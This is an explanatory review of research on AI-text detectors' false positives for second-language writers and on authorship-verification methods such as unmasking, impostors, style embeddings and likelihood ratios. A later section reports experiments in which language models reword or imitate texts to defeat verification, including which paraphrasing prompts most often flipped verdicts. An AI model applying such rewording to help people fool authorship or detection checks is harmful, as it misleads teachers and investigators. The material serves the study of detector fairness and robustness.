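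Most of these effects are small. Only seven of the 13 detectors showed a change large enough to matter by the paper's own standard, and the amount of editing explained at most 4% of the variation in score changes. Because the study includes no manuscripts by native speakers, it can't show whether second-language writers faced more false positives than anyone else. One of the three authors, Gahye Jeong, works for Wordvice, which profits if people believe that editing protects them from detectors, though the mixed results do little to promote that belief.

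None of the 13 detectors is a leading commercial product, so the study doesn't show how Pangram, GPTZero or Turnitin's detector would classify these manuscripts.

### When second-language writers use AI to polish their English

*The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools* (Pratama, 2025, *PeerJ Computer Science*) tested GPTZero, ZeroGPT and a tool called DetectGPT using 72 abstracts of articles published by 2021. Half came from authors at institutions in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom or the United States, and half from authors in countries where most people don't speak English. The study classified authors by workplace, so a Brazilian researcher in Boston would count as a native speaker.

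GPTZero flagged none of the 72 original abstracts. ZeroGPT flagged 7 of the 36 "native" abstracts and 5 of the 36 "non-native" ones, and DetectGPT flagged 10 and 13 of them, respectively. These differences are only two or three abstracts and go in opposite directions, so they aren't evidence of bias. The results aren't strong evidence against bias either, because with only 36 abstracts in each group, GPTZero's true false-positive rate for the non-native authors could still be as high as about 8%.

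The results changed once AI had edited the abstracts. Pratama asked ChatGPT o1 and Gemini 2.0 Pro to improve the clarity and readability of each original, which produced 72 edited versions per group. GPTZero's average AI score was 31% for the native authors' edited abstracts and 45% for the non-native authors'. It scored eight of the native authors' edited abstracts and 18 of the non-native authors' as 100% AI. ZeroGPT and DetectGPT showed no significant difference between the groups.

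The evidence of bias in GPTZero is weaker than Pratama suggests by calling the bias clear. The statistical test treats the ChatGPT and Gemini versions of the same abstract as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The p-value, the chance of a gap at least this large if there were no real difference, was 0.036, which would not be significant after the usual correction for testing three detectors. The paper's figures for missed AI text are also inconsistent, because GPTZero's overall miss rate is given as 2.8%, but the rates for the two equal-sized groups are 2.8% and 8.3%, which can't average to 2.8%.

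Even if the gap is real, it may be because the non-native authors' abstracts ended up with more AI wording. A chatbot asked to improve readability has more to change in a draft with awkward English. Pratama didn't measure how much the chatbots changed. In a later training method, which Adam and colleagues described in 2026, GPTZero trains its detector to recognise polished text but leaves out examples in which the chatbot changed very little, to avoid flagging purely human writing. A detector trained this way should be more likely to detect heavy polishing than light polishing.

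This would still put second-language writers at a disadvantage. Suppose a school lets students use AI to correct their English, and Ruth, whose first language is Portuguese, and a classmate who grew up speaking English give a chatbot the same instruction. If the chatbot changes twice as much in Ruth's essay, a detector may flag only hers, although both students followed the rules.

The choice of chatbot made a bigger difference than the author's country. GPTZero's average score was 56% for abstracts edited by Gemini and 20% for those edited by ChatGPT. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* also used only one model for the rewriting, Gemini, and found that Pangram and GPTZero flagged many human abstracts after Gemini had refined them. In it, Karr and colleagues warn that English learners who use AI for translation or polishing are particularly exposed, but they did not test a group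 of such writers.

### Newer results for Pangram, GPTZero and Turnitin

The most useful recent test of the leading detectors comes from *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, a September 2026 study of applications to an American master's programme. Isley, Gaebler and Goel measured false positives on essays from 2020 to 2022, before applicants had ChatGPT. They found no evidence that GPTZero or the other software they used wrongly flagged international applicants, or people who had submitted English test scores, more often than others.

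They mention this in a footnote and don't give separate rates for the groups, but the overall rates limit how large a difference could be. On average, GPTZero wrongly flagged at least one essay from 0.8% of the applicants, and Pangram from 0.3%. About 21% of applicants across all six years reported English test scores. Assuming the same share in the earlier years, the worst case is that every wrongly flagged applicant belonged to this group. The group's false-positive rate would then be about 4% for GPTZero and 1.4% for Pangram. The rate per essay would be lower, because each applicant submitted at least five.

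These low rates count only essays that GPTZero labelled "AI" with high confidence or that Pangram labelled "AI". If "mixed" results also count, Pangram flagged at least one essay from 6% to 12% of applicants, depending on the year. The study doesn't report whether those extra flags fell more often on second-language writers. Applicants to a competitive American programme probably write better English than many students in a language class. GPTZero gave the researchers free access to its software, but the essays came from the university, so the company didn't choose them.

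The companies' own figures are lower. Emi and Spero reported in 2024 that Pangram flagged none of the 91 TOEFL essays, which they had kept out of its training data, and none of 3,907 essays by English learners in American schools. The larger test is much more convincing, because a detector that flags none of 91 essays could still have a false-positive rate of about 3%, while one that flags none of 3,907 is unlikely to have a rate above 0.1% on similar essays.

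In October 2023 GPTZero replied to the TOEFL study in "ESL Bias in AI Detection is an Outdated Narrative" (ESL stands for English as a second language). Emi and Spero, whose company competes with GPTZero, report that its updated detector still flagged seven of the 91 essays, or one if "possible AI content" doesn't count as a flag. Either result is a large improvement on the 2023 average of 61%.

Al Ali and colleagues ran a different commercial detector, Plagramme, on the same essays. It did well on Czech, flagging 2% of the foreign learners' essays and 1% of the children's. In English, it flagged 23% of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones.

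| Detector | Texts by second-language writers | Wrongly flagged | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven detectors from 2023, on average | 91 TOEFL essays | 61% | Liang and colleagues |
| GPTZero, October 2023 | The same 91 essays | 7.7%, or 1.1% on a lenient count | Emi and Spero (Pangram) |
| Pangram, 2024 | The same 91 essays | 0% | Emi and Spero (Pangram) |
| Pangram, 2024 | 3,907 essays by school pupils learning English | 0% | Emi and Spero (Pangram) |
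| GPTZero, about the end of 2024 | 36 abstracts by authors outside English-speaking countries | 0% | Pratama |
| Plagramme, about 2025 | The same 91 TOEFL essays | 23% | Al Ali and colleagues |

By 2024 the TOEFL essays had also become an unreliable test. They had been public for more than a year, so any company could check its detector against them before release, or even train on them. Emi and Spero say Pangram didn't train on them, but a good score on these essays is now weaker evidence than it would have been in 2023.

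In Pangram's own *DAMAGE* study, training its network on humanized text made it more than ten times as likely to wrongly flag student essays, many of them by second-language writers. If a company makes its detector flag text more readily to catch humanized text, second-language writers may be among the first harmed.

Newer detector versions have very low false-positive rates on writing in general. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) ran Pangram 4 on 20,100 web pages from before AI text was common, and the detector flagged two. GPTZero's advertised rate of less than 0.03% for version 5.0 is also an average over many kinds of human text. The rate for a small group could be much higher than these averages. If second-language writers wrote 1% of the texts and the detector flagged 2% of theirs and nobody else's, the overall rate would be only 0.02%.

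There is much less evidence about Turnitin, even though many universities use it. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), Turnitin responded to the TOEFL study by reporting that second-language writers had significantly more false positives than native speakers only in texts below its suggested minimum of 300 words. Turnitin therefore acknowledges a gap for short texts, which could include exam answers and reading responses. Its claim that there is no significant gap for longer texts rests on its own testing, since neither Pratama nor the admissions study included Turnitin.

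### Which detectors the charge still fits

The charge of bias against second-language writers is most accurate for perplexity-based detectors, at least in English. When Al Ali and colleagues measured perplexity with a newer model, the TOEFL essays still scored lower than the American ones, so a program that flags low perplexity will still flag more of the TOEFL essays. A teacher who pastes an essay into an old or free detector may therefore get the same kind of false positives that were reported in 2023.

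Replacing perplexity with a trained classifier doesn't guarantee fair treatment. MAGE is such a classifier, yet editing out the marks of second-language writing sharply reduced its false positives. Plagramme's scores had almost no relationship with perplexity, but it still flagged nearly a quarter of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones. Something other than predictability, perhaps the format of exam essays, must have caused that difference. In Czech, Plagramme treated foreign learners and native speakers about equally, so a company's results in one language don't show that its detector is fair in another.

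Pangram's own tests on thousands of learners' essays and the independent admissions study both suggest that it has a low false-positive rate on unedited writing, and neither found a disadvantage for second-language writers. GPTZero's record on unedited writing is also good, although the tests that single out second-language writers are smaller. Both detectors may have stopped scoring plain vocabulary as a sign of AI. In Karr and colleagues' tests, both gave higher scores to abstracts with more long and academic words, the reverse of the pattern in 2023. However, that comparison pools human and AI versions, so it doesn't show how the detectors score plain human writing.

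The question remains open for Turnitin and also for Originality.ai, which none of the newer tests of second-language writing included. A university could answer it for its own students by running either detector on essays that second-language and native-speaking students wrote for the same assignments before November 2022.

Even with the best detectors, the clearest remaining risk for second-language writers comes from using AI to improve their English. In the admissions study, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69% of international applicants and 39% of domestic ones in 2025. It rarely flagged the older essays, so most of that gap probably reflects real AI use, which the programme had banned. GPTZero also labels a person's own writing as "AI" if AI has rewritten it, so the figures can't show how many of those applicants wrote the first draft themselves.

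## How authorship verification compares a text with a person's earlier writing

Some detectors may treat Ruth's plain vocabulary as a sign of AI writing. Authorship verification compares her new essay with her own earlier work, so if she has always written plainly, one would expect the new essay to be plain too.

Most methods follow roughly the same procedure:

1. The teacher collects known texts, preferably of the same kind as the questioned one.
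2. A program turns each text into features, which are numbers such as how often "the" or a semicolon occurs per thousand words.
3. The program measures how far the questioned text's numbers are from those of the known texts.
4. It compares this difference with the differences found between other texts whose authors are known.
5. It gives a verdict, or declines to answer if the result is too close to call.

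The fourth step is necessary because two essays by one person never match exactly. Suppose Ruth used "however" four times per thousand words in her old essays and uses it twice per thousand in the new one. The change is a reason for suspicion if students' rates hardly ever change between essays, but not if most students vary that much. The methods below differ mainly in how they determine which differences matter.

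### Unmasking

Koppel and Schler (2004), in *Authorship Verification as a One-Class Classification Problem*, proposed measuring how deep the differences between two bodies of writing go. Koppel, Schler and Bonchek-Dokow (2007) give a fuller account in *Measuring Differentiability* and show why depth matters. They trained separate classifiers to distinguish Nathaniel Hawthorne's *The House of the Seven Gables* from the works of Herman Melville, the works of James Fenimore Cooper and Hawthorne's own other works. Each classifier was more than 98% accurate, including the one that compared Hawthorne with himself, so being easy to tell apart does not prove that two texts have different authors.

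A few words were doing nearly all the work in the Hawthorne comparison. "He" is more common in *The Scarlet Letter*, for example, and "she" in *Gables*. Unmasking removes such words in rounds:

1. Cut the questioned book and the known books into chunks of at least 500 words.
2. In each chunk, count the 250 words that are most common across the two sets.
3. Train a classifier to tell the two sets apart, and measure its accuracy on chunks held back from training.
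4. Delete the three words that point most strongly to one set and the three that point most strongly to the other.
5. Train again on the remaining words, and repeat for several rounds.

When the few words that best distinguish the two sets are removed, accuracy falls sharply if one person wrote both, but slowly if two people did, because many other words still differ. A second classifier, trained on accuracy curves from books of known authorship, then classifies the sets as having the same author or different authors.

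In a test on 21 nineteenth-century books by ten authors, Koppel and Schler's method accepted 19 of the 20 same-author cases and rejected 181 of the 189 different-author cases, a false rejection rate of 5% and a false acceptance rate of 4%. It wrongly rejected George Bernard Shaw's *Pygmalion* and attributed Charlotte Brontë's *The Professor* to each of her sisters. The false rejection rate is only a rough estimate because some of the 20 same-author cases were the same comparison run in both directions, which left 13 distinct curves.

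Those books each ran to at least half a million characters. Ruth's 1,000-word essay would yield two chunks, far too few to train a classifier. In *Generalizing Unmasking for Short Texts*, Bevendorff, Stein and colleagues (2019) worked around this by treating each text as a bag of words and drawing words at random to fill 30 chunks of 700 words. They ran the procedure several times and averaged the curves. On texts of about 4,000 words, the method was right for 73% of 80 test pairs when it had to answer every time. Even this version needs texts about four times as long as Ruth's essay.

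### The impostors method

Other people's writing can serve as a direct yardstick. In *Determining if two documents are written by the same author* (Koppel and Winter, 2014), the comparison texts are called impostors. For Ruth's essay, a common version would work like this:

1. Collect essays by other people, similar in kind to hers.
2. Pick a random part of the features and a random group of the impostor essays.
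3. Check whether the questioned essay is closer to one of Ruth's known essays than to any impostor essay in the group.
4. Repeat with new random choices, typically 100 times.
5. Take the share of rounds in which Ruth's own essays came closest, and accept her as the author if it exceeds a threshold.

Changing the features each round guards against a match that depends on only a few words. If the new essay matches Ruth's old ones only because both contain "whereas" unusually often, the match will disappear in the rounds that leave "whereas" out. A match that appears in almost every round must depend on many habits.

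*Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?* (2026) applied the method to *Frankenstein*, which some people have credited to Shelley's husband, Percy. In every round, the novel was closer to one of Mary Shelley's other novels than to any impostor work, so it received the highest possible score of 1.

According to *Authorship Verification based on Compression-Models* (Halvani, Winter and Graner, 2017), the best entries in the 2013 and 2014 verification contests at PAN, a long-running series of competitions in text forensics, used forms of this method. Koppel and Winter had some success with texts as short as 500 words. But the method is slow, and the pool of impostors must not contain anything by the people under comparison. If the pool included one of Ruth's essays without her name on it, the questioned essay might be closest to that one, and the program would count the match as evidence that she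 didn't write the questioned essay.

The choice of impostors matters even when nobody makes that mistake, because an unlisted writer who resembles the suspect more than the impostors do will pass as the suspect. Suppose the pool consists of essays by American university students, while Ruth and her brother grew up speaking Portuguese and went to the same school in Britain. An essay by her brother may be closer to Ruth's work than to anything in the pool, and the program would then accept it as hers. Koppel and colleagues described this flaw in an earlier, simpler form of the method.

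For similar reasons, a score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance that Ruth wrote the essay. In *Bootstrap Distance Imposters*, Nagy (2024) warns against reading the share of rounds as a probability, because it also depends on the length of the texts and how similar the impostors are. Nagy's version records the *margin* in each round, which is how much closer the nearest known text is than the nearest impostor. If the margins cluster well below zero, the true author may be in the pool, but if they cluster around zero, the author may be neither Ruth nor anyone in the pool. This could help a teacher who has put Ruth's classmates in the pool decide whether to suspect one of them.

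### Feature-vector difference

A program can also learn from examples which differences matter. Feature-vector difference, which Weerasinghe and Greenstadt entered in PAN's 2020 contest, came second there. The program lists each text's features in the same order, subtracts one list from the other and ignores the minus signs. It does this for many pairs of texts, some by one author and some by two, and fits a logistic regression to the results. This gives each difference d a weight w, and turns the weighted sum into a number between 0 and 1:

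- z = b − w₁d₁ − w₂d₂ − w₃d₃ − …
- same-author score = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here b is a constant that the program also learns from the training pairs. The following figures, with only three features, are invented.

| Feature | Ruth's known texts | Questioned essay | Difference | Weight | Weight × difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "However" per 1,000 words | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Commas per 1,000 words | 50 | 62 | 12 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
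| Average letters per word | 4.6 | 4.7 | 0.1 | 4 | 0.4 |

If b is 3, then z is 3 − 2.2, or 0.8, and the score is 0.69. With a threshold of 0.5, the program accepts the essay as Ruth's. If the essay had 80 commas per thousand words instead of 62, z would be −1.0 and the score 0.27, so the program would reject it.

Real versions use far more features. Oliveira and colleagues, who adapted the method for students' work, included sequences of three to six characters, 179 function words (such as "the" and "because"), punctuation, word lengths and vocabulary richness. They also counted grammatical patterns, such as runs of three parts of speech and how a writer builds noun and verb phrases. They chose logistic regression partly because its weights show which features led to a verdict, and a teacher could discuss those with the student.

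The features that most influence an authorship verification model should be checked, because they can reflect a text's topic and reveal very little about the writer's style. For one set of essays, they included the letters "nur", which apparently came from words like "nursing" and an essay about a poem with a nurse in it.

The method ranked pairs only moderately well. Its AUC was 0.68 on English essays by Swedish students, averaging about 840 words, so a different-author pair outscored a same-author pair in about a third of comparisons. On the University of Melbourne students' work, the AUC was 0.79 for short answers averaging 106 words and 0.83 for reports averaging about 1,000. The report figure is rough because it comes from 20 students and 36 test cases.

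### Style embeddings

A neural network can learn its own features instead of counting ones that a person has chosen. It turns each text into a list of numbers called a style embedding. Training moves the embeddings of texts by the same author closer together and those of texts by different authors further apart. One widely used network is LUAR (Learning Universal Authorship Representations). Its developers trained versions of it on posts by many Reddit users.

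Programs usually compare two embeddings, a and b, by cosine distance, which depends on the angle between them:

- cosine distance = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The dot product a · b multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds up the results, while |a| and |b| are the lengths of the two lists when drawn as arrows. For the embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), the dot product is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the distance is 1 − 24/25, or 0.04. Real embeddings contain far more numbers, and no single number has an obvious meaning such as "uses many commas".

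To find out what counts as close, someone has to measure distances between texts of known authorship. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, did this with Amazon reviews of about 700 words by 2,144 people. They drew one pair of reviews by each person and an equal number of pairs by two different people, and repeated the whole exercise ten times. The reviews in a same-author pair always covered different kinds of product, so a shared topic could not explain why they were close. Of the six embedding models they tried, a version of LUAR separated the pairs best, with an AUC of 0.961:

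| | LUAR cosine distance |
|---|---|
| Average for same-author pairs | 0.197 |
| Threshold that best separated the two groups | 0.265 |
| Average for different-author pairs | 0.371 |

Suppose two questioned reviews lie at distances of 0.22 and 0.30 from a reviewer's known work. With a threshold of 0.265, the program accepts the first as the reviewer's own and rejects the second.

Either verdict could be wrong, because the two groups overlap. Some reviews by the same person are more than 0.265 apart, and some by different people are closer than that. The threshold also doesn't account for how consistent a particular person is. Gupta and Ishihara selected the 100 most consistent reviewers for their later experiments, and six representative reviews by each of them were on average 0.131 apart. A distance of 0.22 would be unusual for such a person, but it is below the general threshold, so the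 text would still be accepted as theirs.

A teacher also cannot apply the 0.265 threshold to another embedding model, because the best thresholds for the six models ranged from 0.12 to 0.40 on the same reviews. The threshold may not suit school essays either.

### Likelihood ratios

The verdict "same author" hides whether the distance was 0.05 or 0.26. Forensic analysts therefore prefer to report a likelihood ratio, which expresses how strongly the evidence supports one explanation over the other:

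- likelihood ratio = Pr(this evidence, if the same person wrote both) / Pr(this evidence, if different people did)

For a continuous measurement such as a distance, the two probabilities are the heights of two curves, one for same-author pairs and one for different-author pairs. A ratio of 10 means the evidence is ten times as likely if one person wrote both texts than if different people did, and a ratio of 0.1 means the reverse. Analysts often take the logarithm, so that positive values favour the same author, negative values favour different authors and values near zero are inconclusive. Neither the ratio nor its logarithm is the probability that Ruth wrote the essay, which also depends on how likely that was before anyone compared the texts.

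The ratios for the two reviews can be roughly estimated from Gupta and Ishihara's averages and reported effect size, which imply a typical standard deviation of about 0.07. If the distances for same-author and different-author pairs both follow bell curves with that spread, a distance of 0.22 is about nine times as likely for a same-author pair as for a different-author pair. A distance of 0.30 is only about 1.7 times as likely for a different-author pair, which is very weak evidence.

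But the two groups probably don't have the same spread. The best threshold is closer to the same-author average than to the different-author average, which suggests that same-author distances vary less. Adjusting the spreads so that the curves cross at 0.265 leaves the ratio for a distance of 0.22 at about eight, but makes a distance of 0.30 about ten times as likely for a different-author pair as for a same-author pair. The result for the second review is the same either way, but its strength depends heavily on the shape of the curves, so analysts need to measure that shape on suitable texts instead of assuming it.

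A likelihood ratio should also reflect how unusual the shared habits are. Almost everyone writes "of the", so finding it in both texts proves next to nothing. LambdaG, the method that *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric* introduces, builds this into its calculation. It first replaces most content words with their parts of speech, so that "The war began in 1914" becomes something like "the NOUN VERB in NUMBER". It then builds a small statistical model of Ruth's grammar from her known texts, along with 100 models from samples of other people's sentences. For each word or symbol in the questioned text, it computes

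- log (probability under Ruth's model / probability under another model)

and averages this over the 100 other models. The sum over the whole text is the score. If Ruth often starts a sentence with "however", her model might give the word a probability of 0.02 in that position, where the others give it 0.005. Each time it appears there, it adds log 4, or about 1.4, to her score. An analyst can colour each word by its contribution and see which phrases mattered.

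The linguist Andrea Nini and the other developers of LambdaG argue that it works because much of grammar is habit. One academic may routinely write "it is known that" and another "it is well established that", without either noticing. This explanation is plausible, though the method's accuracy doesn't prove it.

Raw scores are usually not valid likelihood ratios, even when they rank texts well, so analysts calibrate them, often with another logistic regression fitted to pairs of known authorship. They then check the result with Cllr, a measure that penalises ratios favouring the wrong conclusion, and more heavily the stronger they are. Lower is better. A program that always reported a ratio of 1, and so gave no information, would have a Cllr of 1, and anything above that is misleading on average. On academic papers, LambdaG's raw scores had a Cllr of 18.0 because they grossly overstated the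 evidence. Calibration reduced it to 0.89, barely better than no information. On chat messages, calibration reduced it from 2.0 to 0.25.

In their study of AI impersonation, Zeng and Nini calibrated all the verification methods this way, so their scores are meant to show the strength of the evidence as well as its direction.

### Declining to answer

When the evidence is weak, a program can refuse to give a verdict. Ordinary accuracy discourages this, because it counts a refusal as a failure. PAN therefore adopted c@1, from *A simple measure to assess non-response* (Peñas and Rodrigo, 2011), which gives partial credit for unanswered cases:

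- c@1 = (correct answers + unanswered cases × correct answers / all cases) / all cases

Suppose a program judges 100 essays, gets 64 right and 16 wrong, and leaves the other 20 unanswered. Each unanswered essay earns 0.64 of a point, the share of all 100 essays that the program got right, so c@1 is (64 + 12.8)/100, or 0.77. If the program had guessed on those 20 and got half of them right, it would have scored 0.74. If it had left all 100 unanswered, it would have scored zero, because unanswered essays earn no credit when there are no correct answers.

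The measure weights the two kinds of error equally, though one is usually worse than the other. Forensic researchers usually worry most about false acceptances, since a wrong match could help convict someone of sending a threat that another person wrote. Ruth needs protection from false rejections, which a program that is cautious by forensic standards may not provide.

Bevendorff and colleagues set up their version of unmasking to leave a pair undecided when it was too close to call. At one setting, it classified half of the 80 test pairs and made no false acceptances. They describe these 40 answers as all correct, but that would give a c@1 of 0.75, and they report 0.66. The lower score implies about five wrong answers, which must all be false rejections because there were no false acceptances.

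The imbalance can be much worse. Nagy ran a cautious form of the impostors method on the Swedish students' English essays, leaving a case unanswered when the known texts were the closest match in between 11% and 89% of rounds. The program made no false acceptances in 200 cases, but the published scores imply that it accepted only about 8% of the genuine pairs. It left only 27 cases unanswered, so it must have wrongly rejected most of the genuine essays. A school using it to detect ghostwriting would have accused most of its honest students.

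A safer rule for a school would give no answer for a wide range of scores on the "different author" side, and it would need testing on essays the students wrote themselves.

### How length, topic and genre affect accuracy

LambdaG's developers compared it with other methods on twelve collections of English texts. The table shows the share of correct verdicts on seven of them. In half the cases in each collection, the texts being compared had the same author, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

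| Collection | Average words in questioned text | Impostors | Feature-vector difference | LUAR | LambdaG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel and restaurant reviews | 167 | 65% | 51% | 75% | 77% |
| Chat messages | 754 | 92% | 88% | 95% | 96% |
| Product reviews | 868 | 86% | 90% | 88% | 92% |
| Work emails | 882 | 82% | 78% | 72% | 91% |
| News articles | 942 | 68% | 66% | 81% | 71% |
| Question-and-answer posts | 2,114 | 69% | 94% | 61% | 87% |
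| Academic papers | 2,492 | 78% | 71% | 70% | 78% |

Short texts are harder to verify because a habit has fewer chances to appear. If Ruth writes "however" four times per thousand words, a 170-word answer will contain it once or not at all. All four methods did worse on the hotel and restaurant reviews than on the much longer product reviews, and feature-vector difference was no better than guessing.

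Longer texts aren't always easier to verify. The academic papers were the longest texts and among the hardest to verify, probably because academic conventions leave writers less room to differ. A strongly shared style causes the same problem in fiction. Every entrant in PAN's 2014 contest struggled with a set of horror stories in the manner of H. P. Lovecraft. School essays also follow conventions taught to the whole class, so verification would probably be less accurate for Ruth than the results for chat messages suggest.

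A text's topic can make a program accept the wrong author or reject the right one. A four-character sequence such as "f th" usually comes from grammatical phrases like "if the" and "of the", but it also occurs in "grief therapy". If Ruth's earlier essays were about the First World War, her brother's essay on the war may look like hers. If her earlier essays were about photosynthesis, her own essay on the war may look like somebody else's.

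One remedy is to mask the content before comparing the texts. TextDistortion replaces every word outside a list of very common ones with an asterisk, while POSNoise, which LambdaG uses, replaces content words with their part of speech. Masking raised LambdaG's accuracy on all twelve collections, by 0.5 to 8 percentage points.

In the table, LUAR was tested on texts with their content words left in, while the other three methods ignored most content words. This may explain why LUAR did best on the news, since journalists tend to return to the same subjects. It did worst on the question-and-answer posts, a collection built from texts on different topics, where LambdaG and feature-vector difference were far more accurate. LUAR's good results on same-topic collections may therefore overstate how well it recognises style.

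Genre is harder to remove, because people change their grammar as well as their vocabulary when they switch from messages to essays. With the impostors method, a genre mismatch in the comparison texts alone can ruin the result. *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric* describes an experiment by Halvani in which the method verified chat messages with 92% accuracy when the impostor texts were also chats. Accuracy fell to 74% with blogs as impostors, and to 54% with business emails or academic articles. LambdaG was less affected by the mismatch, with roughly 70% accuracy on a different set of chats when the reference sentences came from academic papers.

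A teacher can control some of this by choosing known texts and comparison texts of the same kind as the questioned one. Ruth's earlier history essays, and history essays by students of her age, are more useful than her emails or lab reports. Her essays should also be recent. Huang and colleagues list change over time as an open problem in the field, and a student who is being taught to write better is likely to change faster than a mid-career novelist.

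## How well verification withstands mimicry and obfuscation

In most tests, verification rejects the majority of AI imitations, sometimes more reliably than it rejects text by other people. But the results vary widely. One team's verification models accepted 97% of the news articles that a language model wrote in a particular journalist's style, while another team's program accepted none of the reviews that GPT-5.2 wrote in a particular customer's style. Much of this variation seems to come from the verification method and the texts being compared.

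### Hiding an author and claiming a text

If someone runs an AI-generated essay through a humanizer, the result may get past a detector. But there is no reason to expect it to match that person's own writing style, so authorship verification should reject it.

Obfuscation defeats verification only when the writer wants a mismatch. For example, an employee who sends an anonymous complaint hopes that a comparison with her emails will suggest someone else wrote it, and any large enough change of style can achieve this. Mimicry is harder because the text has to resemble one particular person's writing.

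Even before chatbots existed, people could fool programs that identify authors by their writing style. In experiments published between 2009 and 2012, volunteers tried to hide their own style or imitate another writer's. They weren't professional writers, knew nothing about stylometry and spent little time on the task. Hiding their style still reduced the programs' accuracy to the level of guessing, and their imitations succeeded up to 67% of the time, depending on the program. Machine translation did not hide a text's author. The programs chose an author from a list, so these figures don't carry over directly to verification.

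*Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment* (2026) revisits this work and argues that manually disguising one's writing style is worth studying even if software proves better at it.

After the murders of Danielle Jones in 2001 and Jenny Nicholl in 2005, the killers sent texts to the victims' families from the victims' phones. According to Zeng and Nini, forgeries like these fooled some recipients for a time but did not withstand detailed linguistic analysis.

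Language models make it much easier for people to disguise their writing style. In *Masks and Mimicry*, Alperin, Leekha and colleagues (2025) attacked a verification program based on BigBird, a neural network designed for long texts. They took pairs of texts that the program had correctly attributed to one author, used a language model to reword one text in each pair, and counted how often the verdict changed to "different authors". The texts were pieces of fan fiction and collections of celebrities' tweets, usually about 250 tokens long.

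| Rewording method | Fan fiction: verdict changed | Tweets: verdict changed |
|---|---|---|
| PEGASUS, a model built for summarising | 6% | not tested |
| DIPPER, a model built for paraphrasing | 80% | 54% |
| Mistral, simply asked to paraphrase | 23% | 90% |
| Mistral, asked to think strategically and change at most 30% of the text | 83% | 92% |
| Mistral, asked to take a step back and think strategically | 50% | not tested |
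| Mistral, given a list of stylistic traits to vary | 57% | 92% |

Mistral is a small model that anyone can download, so these attacks need little money or skill, but some of the rewording damaged the meaning. In one original passage, a burst of light makes Voldemort and his followers vanish, but the version from Mistral's "30%" prompt mentions only the enemy's demise. Tweets may have lost more of their meaning than stories did. Mistral's simple paraphrases of fan fiction scored 73 out of 100 on a standard measure of similarity in meaning, while its paraphrases of tweets scored 63.

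The same results are a warning for honest students. If Ruth writes an essay herself and has a chatbot reword it, she has unintentionally obfuscated her own style, and verification may reject the essay as someone else's. Light editing is probably safer. When Alperin and colleagues varied how much of each story they paraphrased, the program performed well until they had reworded about 50% to 60% of it.

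### GPT-4 imitating students

Oliveira and colleagues tested mimicry in the setting closest to Ruth's. They gave GPT-4 one of a student's answers as a sample and asked it to answer a different question in the same style, including the student's quirks and habits. Their feature-vector program then compared the result with the student's real work. The table also includes the other texts they tried and an estimate for the students' own work.

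| Questioned text | Short answers rejected | Reports rejected |
|---|---|---|
| By another student | 62.5% | 68.9% |
| By GPT-4, with no sample | 60.7% | 78.9% |
| By GPT-4, imitating the student | 73.8% | 80.0% |
| By the student (estimate) | about 13% | about 22% |

Asking GPT-4 to imitate a student didn't help it pass as that student. The imitations did worse than its ordinary text on short answers and about the same on reports. Oliveira and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 could copy a student's vocabulary, typing errors and way of organising an answer, but often overdid them. For students with a large vocabulary, it produced flowery language and unnatural phrases.

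A program could reject most imitations simply by rejecting most texts, so it matters how often it rejected the students' own. The paper doesn't give that figure, but its F1 scores allow an estimate. F1 combines the share of genuine texts that a program accepts with the share of its acceptances that are correct. Let t be the share of genuine texts accepted and a the false acceptance rate. With equal numbers of genuine and false cases,

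- F1 = 2t / (1 + t + a)
- t = F1 × (1 + a) / (2 − F1)

For the short answers, F1 was 0.816 and a was 26.2%, so t is 0.816 × 1.262 / 1.184, or 0.87. The program therefore wrongly rejected about 13% of the students' own answers. For the reports, F1 was 0.789 and a was 20%, which makes t about 0.78 and the false rejection rate about 22%.

These are only estimates, because the published scores are averages over several test runs. The genuine texts should have been the same whichever false texts were used, so the other experiments should imply the same false rejection rates. They do give similar rates, 13% to 14% for the short answers and 21% to 22% for the reports.

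In a class of 30 students who all wrote their own work, the program would therefore reject about four submissions if they were short answers, and six or seven if they were reports. The best commercial detectors wrongly flag human text far less often.

The test was also small, since the 80% for the reports is an average over repeated runs of only 18 comparisons. GPT-4 had one sample to work from, often about 100 words long, whereas Ruth could paste in three whole essays and use a newer model.

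### Four ways of prompting GPT-4o

Zeng and Nini gave the imitator more help and used a wider range of verification methods. For each of three collections (work emails, chat messages and tweets), they chose one text by an author who was not a target. GPT-4o then rewrote that text in the style of each target author. They tried four kinds of prompt:

- a single sentence asking for a rewrite in the style of the samples
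- a request for GPT-4o to write its own detailed instructions, which it then followed
- the role of an expert mimic, with a list of features to watch, such as punctuation, rare words and misspellings
- a longer process in which GPT-4o drafted three plans, voted on the best, wrote five versions and voted again

The results were assessed with six verification methods: three neural networks (LUAR, STAR and AdHominem), LambdaG, a version of the impostors method, and n-gram tracing, which looks for short character sequences that both texts share.

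Most of the average scores favoured "different authors", and the elaborate prompts did no better than the single sentence. STAR rejected the imitations firmly, with strongly negative scores on all three collections, while AdHominem's scores stayed near zero, which is little evidence either way. The methods were most confident about the tweets and least about the emails.

LUAR and STAR rejected the imitations more often than they rejected texts by other people. The largest increase was on emails, where LUAR's rejection rate was 69% higher for imitations, in relative terms. This increase is so large partly because LUAR did badly on human text. Since no rejection rate can exceed 100%, LUAR must have rejected at most 59% of the emails by other people and wrongly accepted at least 41%. LambdaG and the impostors method did slightly worse on imitations than on human text.

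Zeng and Nini suggest that the imitations failed partly because GPT-4o varied its wording too much. People repeat phrases they like, so Ruth might use "as a result" four times in an essay, where a model might write "consequently", "therefore" and "this meant that". GPT-4o's imitations scored higher than the target authors' own writing in every collection on three measures of variety, including the number of different words as a share of all words. This would explain why n-gram tracing, which relies on repeated sequences, also became better at rejecting emails when GPT-4o had written them.

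They also suspect that LUAR and STAR may be recognising machine writing in general. In that case, a rejection would still be correct, but it would be weak evidence of how closely the model had imitated the individual's writing.

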